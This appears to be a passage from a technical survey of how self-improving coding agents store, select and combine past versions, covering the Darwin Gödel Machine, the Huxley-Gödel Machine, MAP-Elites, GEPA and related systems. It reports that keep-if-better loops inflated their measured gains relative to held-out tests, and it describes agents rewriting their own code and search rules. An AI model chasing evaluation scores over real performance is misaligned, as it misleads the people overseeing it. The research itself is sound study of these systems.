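Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this range without any scoring. In each of 150 chains, they asked a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to change a short program 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid change. The programs controlled an agent moving around a grid. Programs that differed only in details such as whether the agent turned left or right counted as having the same structure. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a structure that had already appeared in that chain. The typical chain contained about 10 structures, while random edits to the same starting programs produced about 143.

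The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, about as many as random editing did, while a request for a program "with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. Even prompts that seemed to mean the same thing could give very different results, which made the effect hard to predict. Results also varied by model, from only one structure in some Claude Sonnet 4 chains to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on. A new structure is not necessarily a better program. The figures also come from a tiny programming language and from models that are no longer the strongest, so they may not carry over to a current agent editing a large codebase.

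Scoring changes doesn't necessarily keep them varied. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on keep-if-better research loops run for 500 rounds on four language tasks. The edited lines stayed as varied as before, but the number of different kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%, which an operator skimming the code changes could easily miss. By round 300, the loop's measured gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on held-out tests.

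A modified loop by He and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by 69%. It generated several proposals per round, favored kinds of change it had used less often, and rejected proposals too similar to recently accepted ones. It also returned to an earlier checkpoint when the loop's own gains exceeded those on separate tests by too much.

A search can get stuck partly because of the record of past attempts that the model sees. *PACEvolve* (2026) reports that searches which don't find a good solution early are unlikely to find one later, and suggests that summaries of earlier experiments steer the model toward similar ideas. If so, the system can clear that record and keep the current program.

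Tan and colleagues tested this with a "forgetting" step, which deletes every conversation and every stored program except the best one, then gives that program to agents with no memory of how it was found. They took runs that had stalled on the contest problem, either continued them as before or applied the forgetting step, and then allowed 30 more proposals per agent. The gains are averages of three runs.

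| Starting point | Gain if continued | Gain after forgetting | Cost if continued | Cost after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that see each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting took less compute because the model did not have to process a long history with every proposal. The gains varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points for the communicating team. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

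Judging by the logs, many of the stalled agents were probably not at a local optimum. On another task, agents had to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, nearly always after declaring that they had reached a limit. One declared this at 1,710 cycles but later reached 1,644, and the team with forgetting reached 1,077.

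Fresh agents were also more willing to go through a worse version to reach a better one. One team was at 1,201 cycles and improving by only a few cycles at a time when it forgot its history. An agent then tried a different way of reading data, which raised the count to 1,409. Its second attempt only matched the starting point, but it then borrowed a trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136. A strict keep-best rule would have discarded the idea after the first attempt.

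A fresh conversation still draws on the same model's training, so *Diversity over Scale* (2026) proposes having several small models suggest changes to the same parent in every round. Li tried a simpler version on the income task by having OpenAI's Codex advise Claude. Codex contributed some new ideas, one of which got a stalled run improving again, but the average result was 0.9312, no better than Claude achieved alone.

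## Deciding what the archive keeps

Annealing and restarts need only one or two stored versions. An archive may hold dozens or thousands, so it needs a rule for which new versions to store and which old ones to delete. A deleted version can't become a stepping stone, no matter how well the system chooses among the rest.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every version that works. The pseudocode by Zhang and colleagues comes down to six steps:

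1. Test the first agent on a coding benchmark and put it in the archive with its score.
2. Pick parents from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
3. Have each parent rewrite a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on the benchmark.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive with its score. Otherwise, discard it.
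6. Go back to step 2 until the rounds run out, then return the whole archive.

In symbols, adding a child in step 5 is

A ← A ∪ {(c, s)}

where A is the archive, c is the child, s is its score, and ∪ adds the new entry to those already there. Zhang and colleagues also ran a keep-latest system for comparison. Its pseudocode differs only in this line, which becomes A ← {(c, s)}, so the new child replaces everything stored before it.

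Neither line compares s with any other score. A child that scores 17% when its parent scored 20% enters the archive just as one that scores 50% does, and nothing is ever removed.

Each child is first tested on ten benchmark tasks to check whether it can still edit code. Children that pass attempt another 50, and on SWE-bench the strongest attempt 200 in total. Some scores in the archive are therefore much more reliable than others.

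In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) passed the check, so the archive ended up with 42 agents, including the first. Some of the 39 discarded children may have contained a good idea and one fatal bug. AIDE can repair broken programs because they don't have to repair themselves, whereas a broken agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have to. Its parent could try instead, but the procedure has no such step.

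The pseudocode shows only each agent's code and score, but the system also needs a record of each agent's parent and the logs of its attempts at benchmark tasks. The rule for picking parents uses the number of children each agent has, and the model that suggests the next change is given the log of a failed attempt. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, even the first agent comes with its logs and scores for both benchmarks. The record of parents and code changes also helps with safety, since people can trace where a change came from and go back to a version without it.

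Storing all this costs little compared with producing it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, while its code and logs are just files on a disk. There is no need to delete anything to save storage in a run of 80 rounds. But if everything is kept, each new agent competes with all the others to be picked as a parent. In a search that tests thousands of programs, weak near-copies could take up much of the budget, so many systems store fewer versions.

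### One version of each kind

Some older search methods stored versions because they were different, whether or not they were good. In novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, the user defines a way to measure how far apart two behaviors are. For robots in a maze, this could be the distance between the places where they end up. The algorithm stores earlier behaviors so that it can tell whether a new one is different, and it favors robots that end up somewhere unfamiliar, even if that is farther from the exit. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search can do better on deceptive problems than a search for performance, but that it works poorly when the range of possible behaviors is very large.

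Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, also uses performance to decide which versions to keep. The user chooses a few features that distinguish versions, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a niche. The algorithm starts with some random versions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied niche at random, changes a copy of the version stored there to make a child, and measures the child's score and features. If the niche that matches those features is empty, the child fills it. If the niche is occupied, the algorithm keeps the child only if it scores higher than the current version, which it then replaces. The result is a map of, say, the fastest robot found at each height and weight.

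A heavy robot therefore only has to beat other robots of similar size. Its children may also belong to other niches. Mouret and Clune consider this an advantage, because the best route to a fast light robot may start from a heavy one.

The choice of niches can decide whether the search succeeds. In the three-feature example, suppose agents are sorted into niches by how many features they have. The archive keeps C (24%) in the one-feature niche and rejects A and B. But it can still keep B+C (22%), because the two-feature niche is empty. Adding A gives A+B+C (23%), which fills the three-feature niche, and removing C then produces A+B (35%).

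Suppose there are only two niches, one for agents with C and one for agents without it. C (24%) holds the first and the original version (20%) holds the second. Any single change to either gives a version that is already in the archive or one that scores lower than the version in its niche, so the search stays at 24%, as hill climbing did.

Adding more features to the map makes this less likely, but the number of niches grows quickly. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 niches and six make a million. With a million niches, a run that produces 80 agents would rarely put two in the same one, so MAP-Elites would keep nearly every agent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

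*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026), a system in which language models write and improve programs, avoids this by fixing the number of niches in advance. It places a set of reference points among the possible feature values and assigns each program to the nearest one. The features can describe the code, such as its length or number of loops, or its behavior when run, such as its running time or score on each task. LEVI begins by asking a language model for several programs that work in different ways, and uses even the weak ones to set up the archive. If a model later proposes a near-copy of a stored program, the copy falls into an occupied niche and replaces the program there only if it scores higher.

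LEVI achieved the best result on six of seven problems in computer systems research. It cost $4.50 to $12.50 per problem, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs of competing systems. Not all of the savings came from the archive, because LEVI also gave about 90% of its edits to a small model.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, used niches to explore video games. It grouped similar screens and stored a way back to each group, such as a saved game state. Earlier game-playing agents could lose track of a promising place, or take so many random actions on the way back that they never reached it. Go-Explore returned to a stored place before exploring. Zhang and colleagues say it inspired how the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents.

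FunSearch keeps its programs varied by dividing them into separate populations called islands, rather than by using features to define niches. In this system, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, a language model writes new versions of stored programs. To choose a program to build on, FunSearch picks an island and then a program on that island, favoring high scores. A strong program on one island therefore can't crowd out weaker programs on another. From time to time, though, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the surviving islands.

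Islands resemble the independent climbs described earlier, except that the resets move effort to wherever scores are highest. That helps if the low-scoring islands would not have improved. But if one island has reached C (24%) and another has reached A (17%), a reset clears the island with A, even though A is one change away from 35%. The islands may also turn out alike, because the language model can produce the same idea on every island.

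### Versions that no other version beats

Benchmark results also show how versions differ, since each version solves its own set of tasks. Suppose an archive has room for two of these three versions:

| Version | Tasks solved | Score | Top-two rule | No-other-beats-it rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | Keep | Keep |
| Y | 1 and 2 | 50% | Keep | Delete |
| Z | 4 | 25% | Delete | Keep |

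One version dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. X dominates Y because it solves everything Y solves and also task 3. No version dominates Z, because only Z solves task 4. The versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto front. The top-two rule keeps the versions with the higher scores but discards Z, and so loses the only working method for task 4.

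*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system that rewrites the prompts of a program built around a frozen model. To pick a parent, the system finds the best score on each validation task and lists the versions that achieved it. It drops any listed version that another one dominates, then picks among the rest at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has or shares the best score. In the example, it would pick X three-quarters of the time and Z one-quarter. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares several ways of improving agents, notes that this can keep task specialists available as parents.

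*AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that GEPA keeps Y in its pool of stored versions even after dropping it from the list of possible parents. But X stays in the pool too and dominates Y, so Y can't become a parent again unless new test results change the comparison.

GEPA is stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine about what it stores. It adds a child to the pool only if the child beats its parent on a small batch of training tasks. The logging edit described earlier left the score unchanged, so it would fail this test. The 17% version would also fail unless it got a lucky batch. GEPA can keep improving Z while X is far ahead, but each step in any lineage has to raise the score on its batch.

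*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that deletes versions. A coding agent improves written descriptions of the functions in a program. To test the descriptions, it rebuilds the code from them alone and runs tests on each function. A better description of one function can break another, either because the second function calls the first or because the model reads all the descriptions together. One overall score would hide these trade-offs, so the system records a pass rate for every function. Cheng and colleagues say that one set of descriptions dominates another if its pass rate is at least as high on every function. A new set enters the archive if no stored set dominates it, and it pushes out any that it dominates. A new set with exactly the same pass rates as a stored one therefore stays out.

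SpecForge beat the strongest competing method by an average of 5.7 percentage points across five language models, and it solved 94.9% of the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are for the whole system, which also fixes the functions that a given function calls before working on that function, and tries several rewrites based on different subsets of the failed tests.

The no-other-beats-it rule is based only on what a version can do now, so it would drop Y even if Y had simpler code than X and were easier to improve. The rule would keep the 17% version only if no other stored version solved all the same tasks and at least one more.

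The rule also becomes less selective as the number of tasks grows. With four pass-or-fail tasks, the archive can hold at most six versions with different results without one dominating another, each solving a different pair of tasks. With ten tasks the limit is 252, and with 50 it is more than 100 trillion.

Luck makes this worse. Suppose no version has yet solved 25 of the tasks, and a weak agent has a 2% chance of passing each of them by accident. The chance that it passes at least one is

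1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

and a single lucky pass earns it a place in the archive. An average score would hardly change, but this rule treats the agent as the only specialist in that task. Running the task again before admitting the agent would catch most of these cases, at the cost of more testing.

### Going back without branching

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, the 1990s method that undoes changes if they haven't increased the rate of reward, keeps old versions in a stack. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that can change its own policy, meaning the rules by which it acts and learns. Before each change, it saves the parts it is about to replace on top of the stack. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether the latest surviving change has sped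 up the learner's reward:

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

Here t is the current time and R is the total reward so far. The latest surviving change, or batch of changes, began at t′, and the one before it began at t″. If the inequality is false, the algorithm restores the old parts, removes them from the stack and tests the next change down.

Suppose a learner had earned a total of 100 units of reward when it made its first change at time 100, and 300 when it made its second at time 200. By time 300, it has earned 450. It has earned 1.5 units per time step since the second change and 1.75 since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first change because 1.75 is higher than the learner's lifetime average of 1.5.

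The average since a change includes everything that happened after it, so a change gets credit for later improvements it made possible. The logging edit could pass this test if the date repair came before the next check.

The learner can also cross a valley between checks. An agent with only C could add A (21%), add B (23%) and remove C (35%). If it then stayed at 35% for long enough, all three changes would pass, but a check right after the first change would undo it. The timing of the checks therefore matters a great deal. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) states that the learner can learn to delay a check until its reward statistics are reliable.

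A learner that stores its old versions in a stack can return to one only by discarding everything that came after it, so it can't keep separate branches. If it abandons one approach and tries another that turns out worse, it can't go back to the first, whereas an archive would still have both.

### Combining what different versions have learned

Old versions are useful as more than starting points. Their code contains working parts, and their logs show how they solved a task or where they went wrong. If the archive holds X and Z, it may be more useful to find out how Z solved task 4 and get X to do the same than to start again from Z.

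Stored versions can also show a model what not to repeat. At regular intervals, and when progress stalls, LEVI gives a large language model strong programs from several distant niches and asks it for a new program that belongs to none of their families.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group-Evolving Agents* that the Darwin Gödel Machine wastes much of the variety in its archive because each agent sees only its own record, so branches never learn from each other. Their system uses the same kind of archive and much the same admission test, but it picks two parents per round and pools their records. The pool contains each parent's past code changes and its failed attempt at a task, with the log and test result. Each parent reads the whole pool and then edits its own code. A useful tool from one lineage can therefore appear in another without anyone merging the two programs.

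The table compares the best agent from each system. Each system produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Benchmark | Separate branches | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Both systems switched to a stronger language model partway through, so much of their improvement over the first agent may come from the model. The gap between the two systems is more informative, because both used the same models on the same schedule. Sharing may not explain the whole gap, though, since the systems also pick parents differently. Weng and colleagues' rule favors agents that solve an unusual set of tasks.

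Sharing also helped with repairs, since a damaged agent could learn from the record of a healthy one. When Weng and colleagues introduced bugs into the agents' own programs, the sharing system fixed them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the system with separate branches.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions more precisely. Its system can base an edit on one failed attempt, as earlier systems do, or on the same agent's attempts at two different tasks. It can also compare attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. If X failed task 4 and Z solved it, the system gives X both logs and asks it to work out what Z did differently. X then writes its own version of the method rather than copying Z's code, which might not fit X's program.

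This only works if different lineages have attempted the same tasks. So when the system chooses an agent's next test task, it favors tasks that another agent has already failed. The comparisons need no extra tests because they use logs already in the archive.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. A failed task depends on several parts of an agent, and the log doesn't show which one is at fault. The chance that an edit fixes a real fault is

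p = s × (faulty parts among the suspects / all suspects)

where s is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has picked a faulty part. Suppose the task depends on five parts, one of which is faulty, and s is 60%. The chance of fixing it is then 12%. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the list of suspects shrinks to two and the chance rises to 30%. The model assumes that the comparison is sound. If the two failures have different causes, the real fault may not be among the parts they share.

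With a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. When Liu and colleagues ran the finished agent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%, which suggests that the new code does more than work around Qwen's weaknesses. They also report consistent gains over earlier archive systems. Those gains are better evidence for the comparisons than the rise from 50.8%, because an archive without the comparisons would also have improved the agent.

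A system can even combine new versions instead of choosing a winner. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, by Ren, Rong and colleagues (November 2026), presents ELITE, which never tests its new versions on benchmark tasks during the run. In each round, ELITE lists several weaknesses in the current agent's code and writes a separate child to address each one. Simple automatic checks remove children that don't compile or lack a required part. A language model then reads the remaining programs and judges which of their new mechanisms work well together, which overlap or conflict, and which are unfinished or too complicated. It then writes a single new version of the parent that combines a compatible set of these mechanisms.

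ELITE combines siblings from the same round, not old versions from different lineages. It keeps a short history of earlier changes and the reasons for them, but doesn't go back to branch from an ancestor. If the combined version passes stricter checks, it replaces the parent, whether or not it is better at coding. In effect, ELITE follows the keep-latest rule and relies on careful reading to avoid bad changes.

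Ren and colleagues tested the finished agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants perform, reached 88.3%. The 1.1-point gap between ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine is smaller than one task's share of the score. ELITE ran 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

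Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks. Even with these checks, ELITE cannot detect during a run that an agent still works but has become worse at solving tasks.

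## Choosing which old version to branch from

An archive helps only if the system goes back to the right version, and this becomes less likely as the archive grows. In the three-feature example, the run reached 35% because the system picked the 17% version as a parent. The archive held four versions at that point, so a random pick would have chosen that version a quarter of the time. In an archive of 40, finding it would have taken 40 random picks on average.

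Versions that arrive late have the worst odds. Suppose the system picks one parent at random in each round and every child enters the archive. The chance that it has still never picked the tenth version after picking from an archive of 80 is

(9/10) × (10/11) × … × (79/80) = 9/80 ≈ 11%

The chance for the fortieth version is 39/80, or 49%. Picking the 17% version once may not be enough, because only one of its three possible changes, adding B, leads to 35%.

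A system that always branches from the top scorer avoids this problem, but then it is just hill climbing, even if it keeps its old versions. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse under that rule. Most archive systems favor high-scoring versions but sometimes branch from others.

### Balancing score against number of children

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each agent a weight and picks parents at random in proportion to their weights:

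weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second factor starts at 1 and falls to a half after one working child, a third after two, and so on. Here is how the rule works for an archive of three agents:

| Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Share of picks |
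|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.500 | 1/6 | 0.083 | 39.3% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 56.2% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.047 | 1/5 | 0.009 | 4.5% |

The system picks the middling agent 56% of the time because that agent has no working children yet. Once it has one, its weight halves to 0.060, and the agent that scored 50% is again the most likely of the three to be picked. The system therefore picks high-scoring agents more often but still branches from others. An agent that scored 50% needs ten working children before one that scored 20% and has none becomes a more likely parent.

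In the three-feature example, the rule gives the stepping stone, A, a good chance of being picked. After the third step, the archive holds the original version (20%, two children), C (24%, one child), A+C (21%, no children) and A (17%, no children). The system picks A 26% of the time, slightly more often than C and more than twice as often as the original version.

This depends on the archive being small and all the scores being low. If the archive also held 20 untried agents that scored 40%, the chance of picking A would fall to about 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent keeps a non-zero chance of being picked, so any path can still be explored with enough computing power. But at 0.6% per pick, it would take about 155 picks on average to select A, and their runs produced only 80 children.

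The second factor counts only working children, and nearly half of the children in the SWE-bench run failed the check for basic editing ability. If all of an agent's children fail, the factor stays at 1, and the system goes on picking that agent as though it were untried. That makes sense if the failures were bad luck, but if the agent has become bad at editing code, the system keeps branching from an agent that is unlikely to produce working children.

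The system also picks several parents at once, two on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. It can pick the same agent more than once in a batch, since the children factor doesn't change until a child is finished.

With a fixed midpoint of 50%, the formula gives better agents little advantage when all the scores are high. An agent that scores 90% is only 3% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 80% and has the same number of children. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed midpoint with the average of the three highest scores in the archive. If those scores are 80%, 85% and 90%, the midpoint is 85%, and the 90% agent becomes 65% more likely to be picked than the 80% one.

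When scores are low, the moving midpoint can have the opposite effect. In the table above, the midpoint would be 33%. The 50% agent would then be on the flatter upper part of the curve, where its lead in score counts for less, and the untried 30% agent's share of picks would rise from 56% to 70%. The rule adapts to the scores the system has reached, but it still assumes that if two agents have the same number of children, the higher-scoring one is the better parent.

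### Potential that a score does not show

Biology offers an exception to that assumption. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* and frozen samples every 500 generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed ancestors from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. They reported in 2008 that citrate use evolved again in a few of the replays, but only in those that started from generation 20,000 or later.

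None of those ancestors could grow on citrate, so all of them would have scored zero on a test of citrate use. But the later ones already had mutations that made their descendants more likely to evolve the ability. The biologists could detect this potential only by growing many descendants.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, apply the same idea to coding agents. Their system judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term for a common ancestor and everything that descends from it. The quantity they would ideally like to know is

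CMP(a) = the expected score, at the end of the run, of the best agent in a's clade

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. A middling agent has a high CMP if its line is likely to produce an excellent one. The system can't look into the future, so it uses the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by a's clade / tests taken by a's clade

Suppose agent X passed 30 of 60 tests, and each of its five children passed 24 of 60. Its clade passed 150 of 360, or 42%. Agent Y passed 18 of 60, but each of its two children passed 30 of 60, so its clade passed 78 of 180, or 43%. Y now ranks slightly above X, although its own score is 20 percentage points lower. The system will usually branch from one of Y's children rather than from Y, because each child is its own clade with a pass rate of 50%. The main effect is to lower the rank of X, which scored well but whose children scored worse.

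A clade's average score is a cautious estimate of its best agent's performance. It draws on far more tests than any one agent's score, so luck affects it less. But many failed experiments can lower the average enough to obscure one excellent descendant. The system partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues use a different measure based on descendants to choose, after a run, which agent to carry over to a new kind of task. They take the largest gain any descendant made over the agent and discount it by the number of generations it took, because the original agent contributed less to a distant improvement. The clade average, by contrast, gives a great-grandchild's test result the same weight as a child's.

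### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that, under some strong assumptions, a system with access to true CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, searching for proofs uses no resources, and each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget. In this setting, the machine is given a parent, its child and the remaining budget, and must continue from either the parent or the child. CMP is the expected final score from each choice, so picking the one with the larger value is optimal.

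The theorem doesn't apply to the estimate, which describes past results rather than future ones. This matters most for new agents. An agent without descendants is the only member of its clade, so its estimated CMP is its own score. The agent with the logging edit described earlier would look no more promising under this measure than under hill climbing until it had a child. Unlike hill climbing, the system gives agents with uncertain estimates a chance to have children.

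### Sampling under uncertainty

The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. For every agent, the system draws a random number from a probability distribution (a beta distribution) based on the clade's results:

draw(a) ~ Beta(τ × (1 + passes), τ × (1 + failures))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. When τ is 1, the draws for a clade that has passed 3 of 6 tests center on 50% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so it will sometimes beat a clade with a better record. If it has passed 150 of 300, the standard deviation is only 3 points. Clades with few tests therefore sometimes supply the parent without needing a separate bonus for having few children, and they do so less often as poor results come in.

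The factor τ makes the system explore less over time. It equals the total budget divided by what remains, so it rises from 1 at the start to 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth is left. By then, the clade with 3 passes in 6 tests has a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 17. Exploring less near the end is sensible because there is no time to build on a stepping stone found in the last few rounds.

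Earlier systems create an agent and test it straight away on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats creating and testing as separate choices. It creates a new agent whenever

number of agents ≤ (number of tests so far)^0.6

and otherwise runs one more test. After 100 tests, this allows about 16 agents, and after 800 tests about 55. A system that gave each new agent 60 tests would have created only 13 by then.

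The system also uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test next, but with each agent's own results instead of its clade's. It then gives that agent a single task. An agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops using the budget, while a promising older one can get more tests.

A new agent's early results look too good because several tests run at the same time and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, but their success rates then dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after more than 50 tests, but most agents never get that many with this schedule.

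### Does a clade predict better than a score?

To find out, Wang and colleagues looked back at completed runs and compared the number the system had used to judge each agent with the best score any of that agent's descendants had reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and the system built by Robeyns and colleagues, that number is the agent's own score. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, because that branch included the score being predicted.

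The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the weighted columns, agents with more test results behind their estimates count for more.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
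| Huxley-Gödel Machine (clade) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score is therefore a weak predictor of its descendants' success. In the weighted SWE-bench figures, the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in that success in the Darwin Gödel Machine, while the clade estimate accounts for about 60% in the system that uses it.

The advantage is less certain than those two numbers suggest. Without weighting, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444. Each system also grew its own tree of agents, so the correlations describe different sets of agents. Finally, the clade estimate uses results from an agent's other branches, which don't exist when the system first has to decide whether to branch from that agent.

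### Results and cost

In the main comparison, each system had 800 tests and began with the same agent, which scored 40% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot. The hours are processor time allocated to the run.

| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
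| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the system built by Robeyns and colleagues ran into repeated errors after 360 tests, when its requests became too long for the language model. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on the experiments with all three systems, and kept the cost down by using cheaper models for testing, such as GPT-5 mini.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves a lot of time but scores only slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its 3.4-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to two tasks out of 60, and those 60 tasks also guided the search. The systems also differ in more than how they pick parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and starts new work as soon as a processor is free, which probably explains much of the time saved. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole design than for the clade measure.

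In Ren and colleagues' later experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine again did only slightly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine but took a little over a third as long.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried that agent on tasks from another collection, SWE-bench Lite, that are not in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, while the starting agent solved 34.8%, so much of the improvement carried over to new tasks. They did not run the other two systems at this scale.

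One agent from their experiments shows why an agent's potential can differ from its score. It had rewritten its own editing procedure so that a single instruction to improve itself led to several rounds of self-modification. A coding benchmark doesn't measure that ability, but every descendant that inherits it can use it.

### Growing children from every parent

Correlations from finished runs are skewed because the system gives more turns to agents it already favors, so those agents have more chances to produce a strong descendant. A fairer test gives every parent the same number of children.

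*Beneath the Surface* (November 2026) reports such a test. It used two benchmarks, one of customer-service tasks at a bank and one of coding tasks in a command-line terminal. It also used two kinds of agent, one whose source code the system could edit and one in which it could change only outer parts such as prompts and skills. Each combination of benchmark and agent type had four parents, the best agent from each of four self-improvement methods. Every parent got three children, and the same procedure proposed the changes for all of them. The experimenters then compared the children's average score on test tasks with their parent's.

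In all four pools, the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose children improved most. The experimenters also worked out how often three existing selection rules would have picked the parent with the largest improvement:

| Benchmark | Editable parts | Existing rules | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Source code | 17.5% | 25% |
| Banking | Outer parts only | 8.8% | 25% |
| Terminal | Source code | 59.5% | 25% |
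| Terminal | Outer parts only | 55.7% | 25% |

The rules did worse than chance on the banking tasks but more than twice as well as chance on the terminal tasks. This is consistent with the first result, because the rules use training or validation scores rather than test scores and don't always pick the top scorer. It also suggests that a rule that works well for coding agents may be wrong for other kinds of agents.

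With only four pools, the top scorer would miss first place in all of them 32% of the time (0.75⁴) even if scores had nothing to do with improvement. The measure of improvement also puts top scorers at a disadvantage, because they have less room to improve. And if a parent's high score was partly luck, its children will tend to score closer to the parent's true level and appear to have improved less.

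The parent whose children improve on it most also isn't always the parent with the best children. Suppose a 70% parent has children that average 71%, and a 60% parent has children that average 66%. The second line is improving faster, but an operator who has only one round left should still branch from the first. The second line is the better choice only if it keeps up its pace for long enough to overtake the first, and one generation of children isn't enough to tell whether it would.

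The experimenters used their findings to design a new method, Audit-Guided Evolution, which still picks the agent with the highest validation score. Only when several agents tie does it prefer the one that has lost the fewest of the tasks the original agent could solve. The new method had the best average success rate in all four settings, but it also changed how the system diagnoses failures, edits agents and decides what to admit, so the result is little evidence for or against the selection rule.

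A good parent can still produce a bad child, so some effort may be better spent on improving the change itself. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) keeps the *Hyperagents* selection rule and adds a model that uses the archive's records to forecast how a proposed change will affect each task. If the forecast falls below the parent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise the change before testing. On 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, the selected agents improved on the original agent by 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 points for unmodified *Hyperagents* (medians of five runs).

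### Letting the agent rewrite the rule

The right balance between branching from the best version and branching from others may change during a run. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present an agent that can rewrite its own search procedure as it works, including the rule for picking parents. They tested it on 21 problems in areas such as contest programming, mathematics and code for graphics chips, giving it 100 attempts per problem to write a better program. The agent started with a simple rule that favored high scores and changed it on 19 of the 21 problems.

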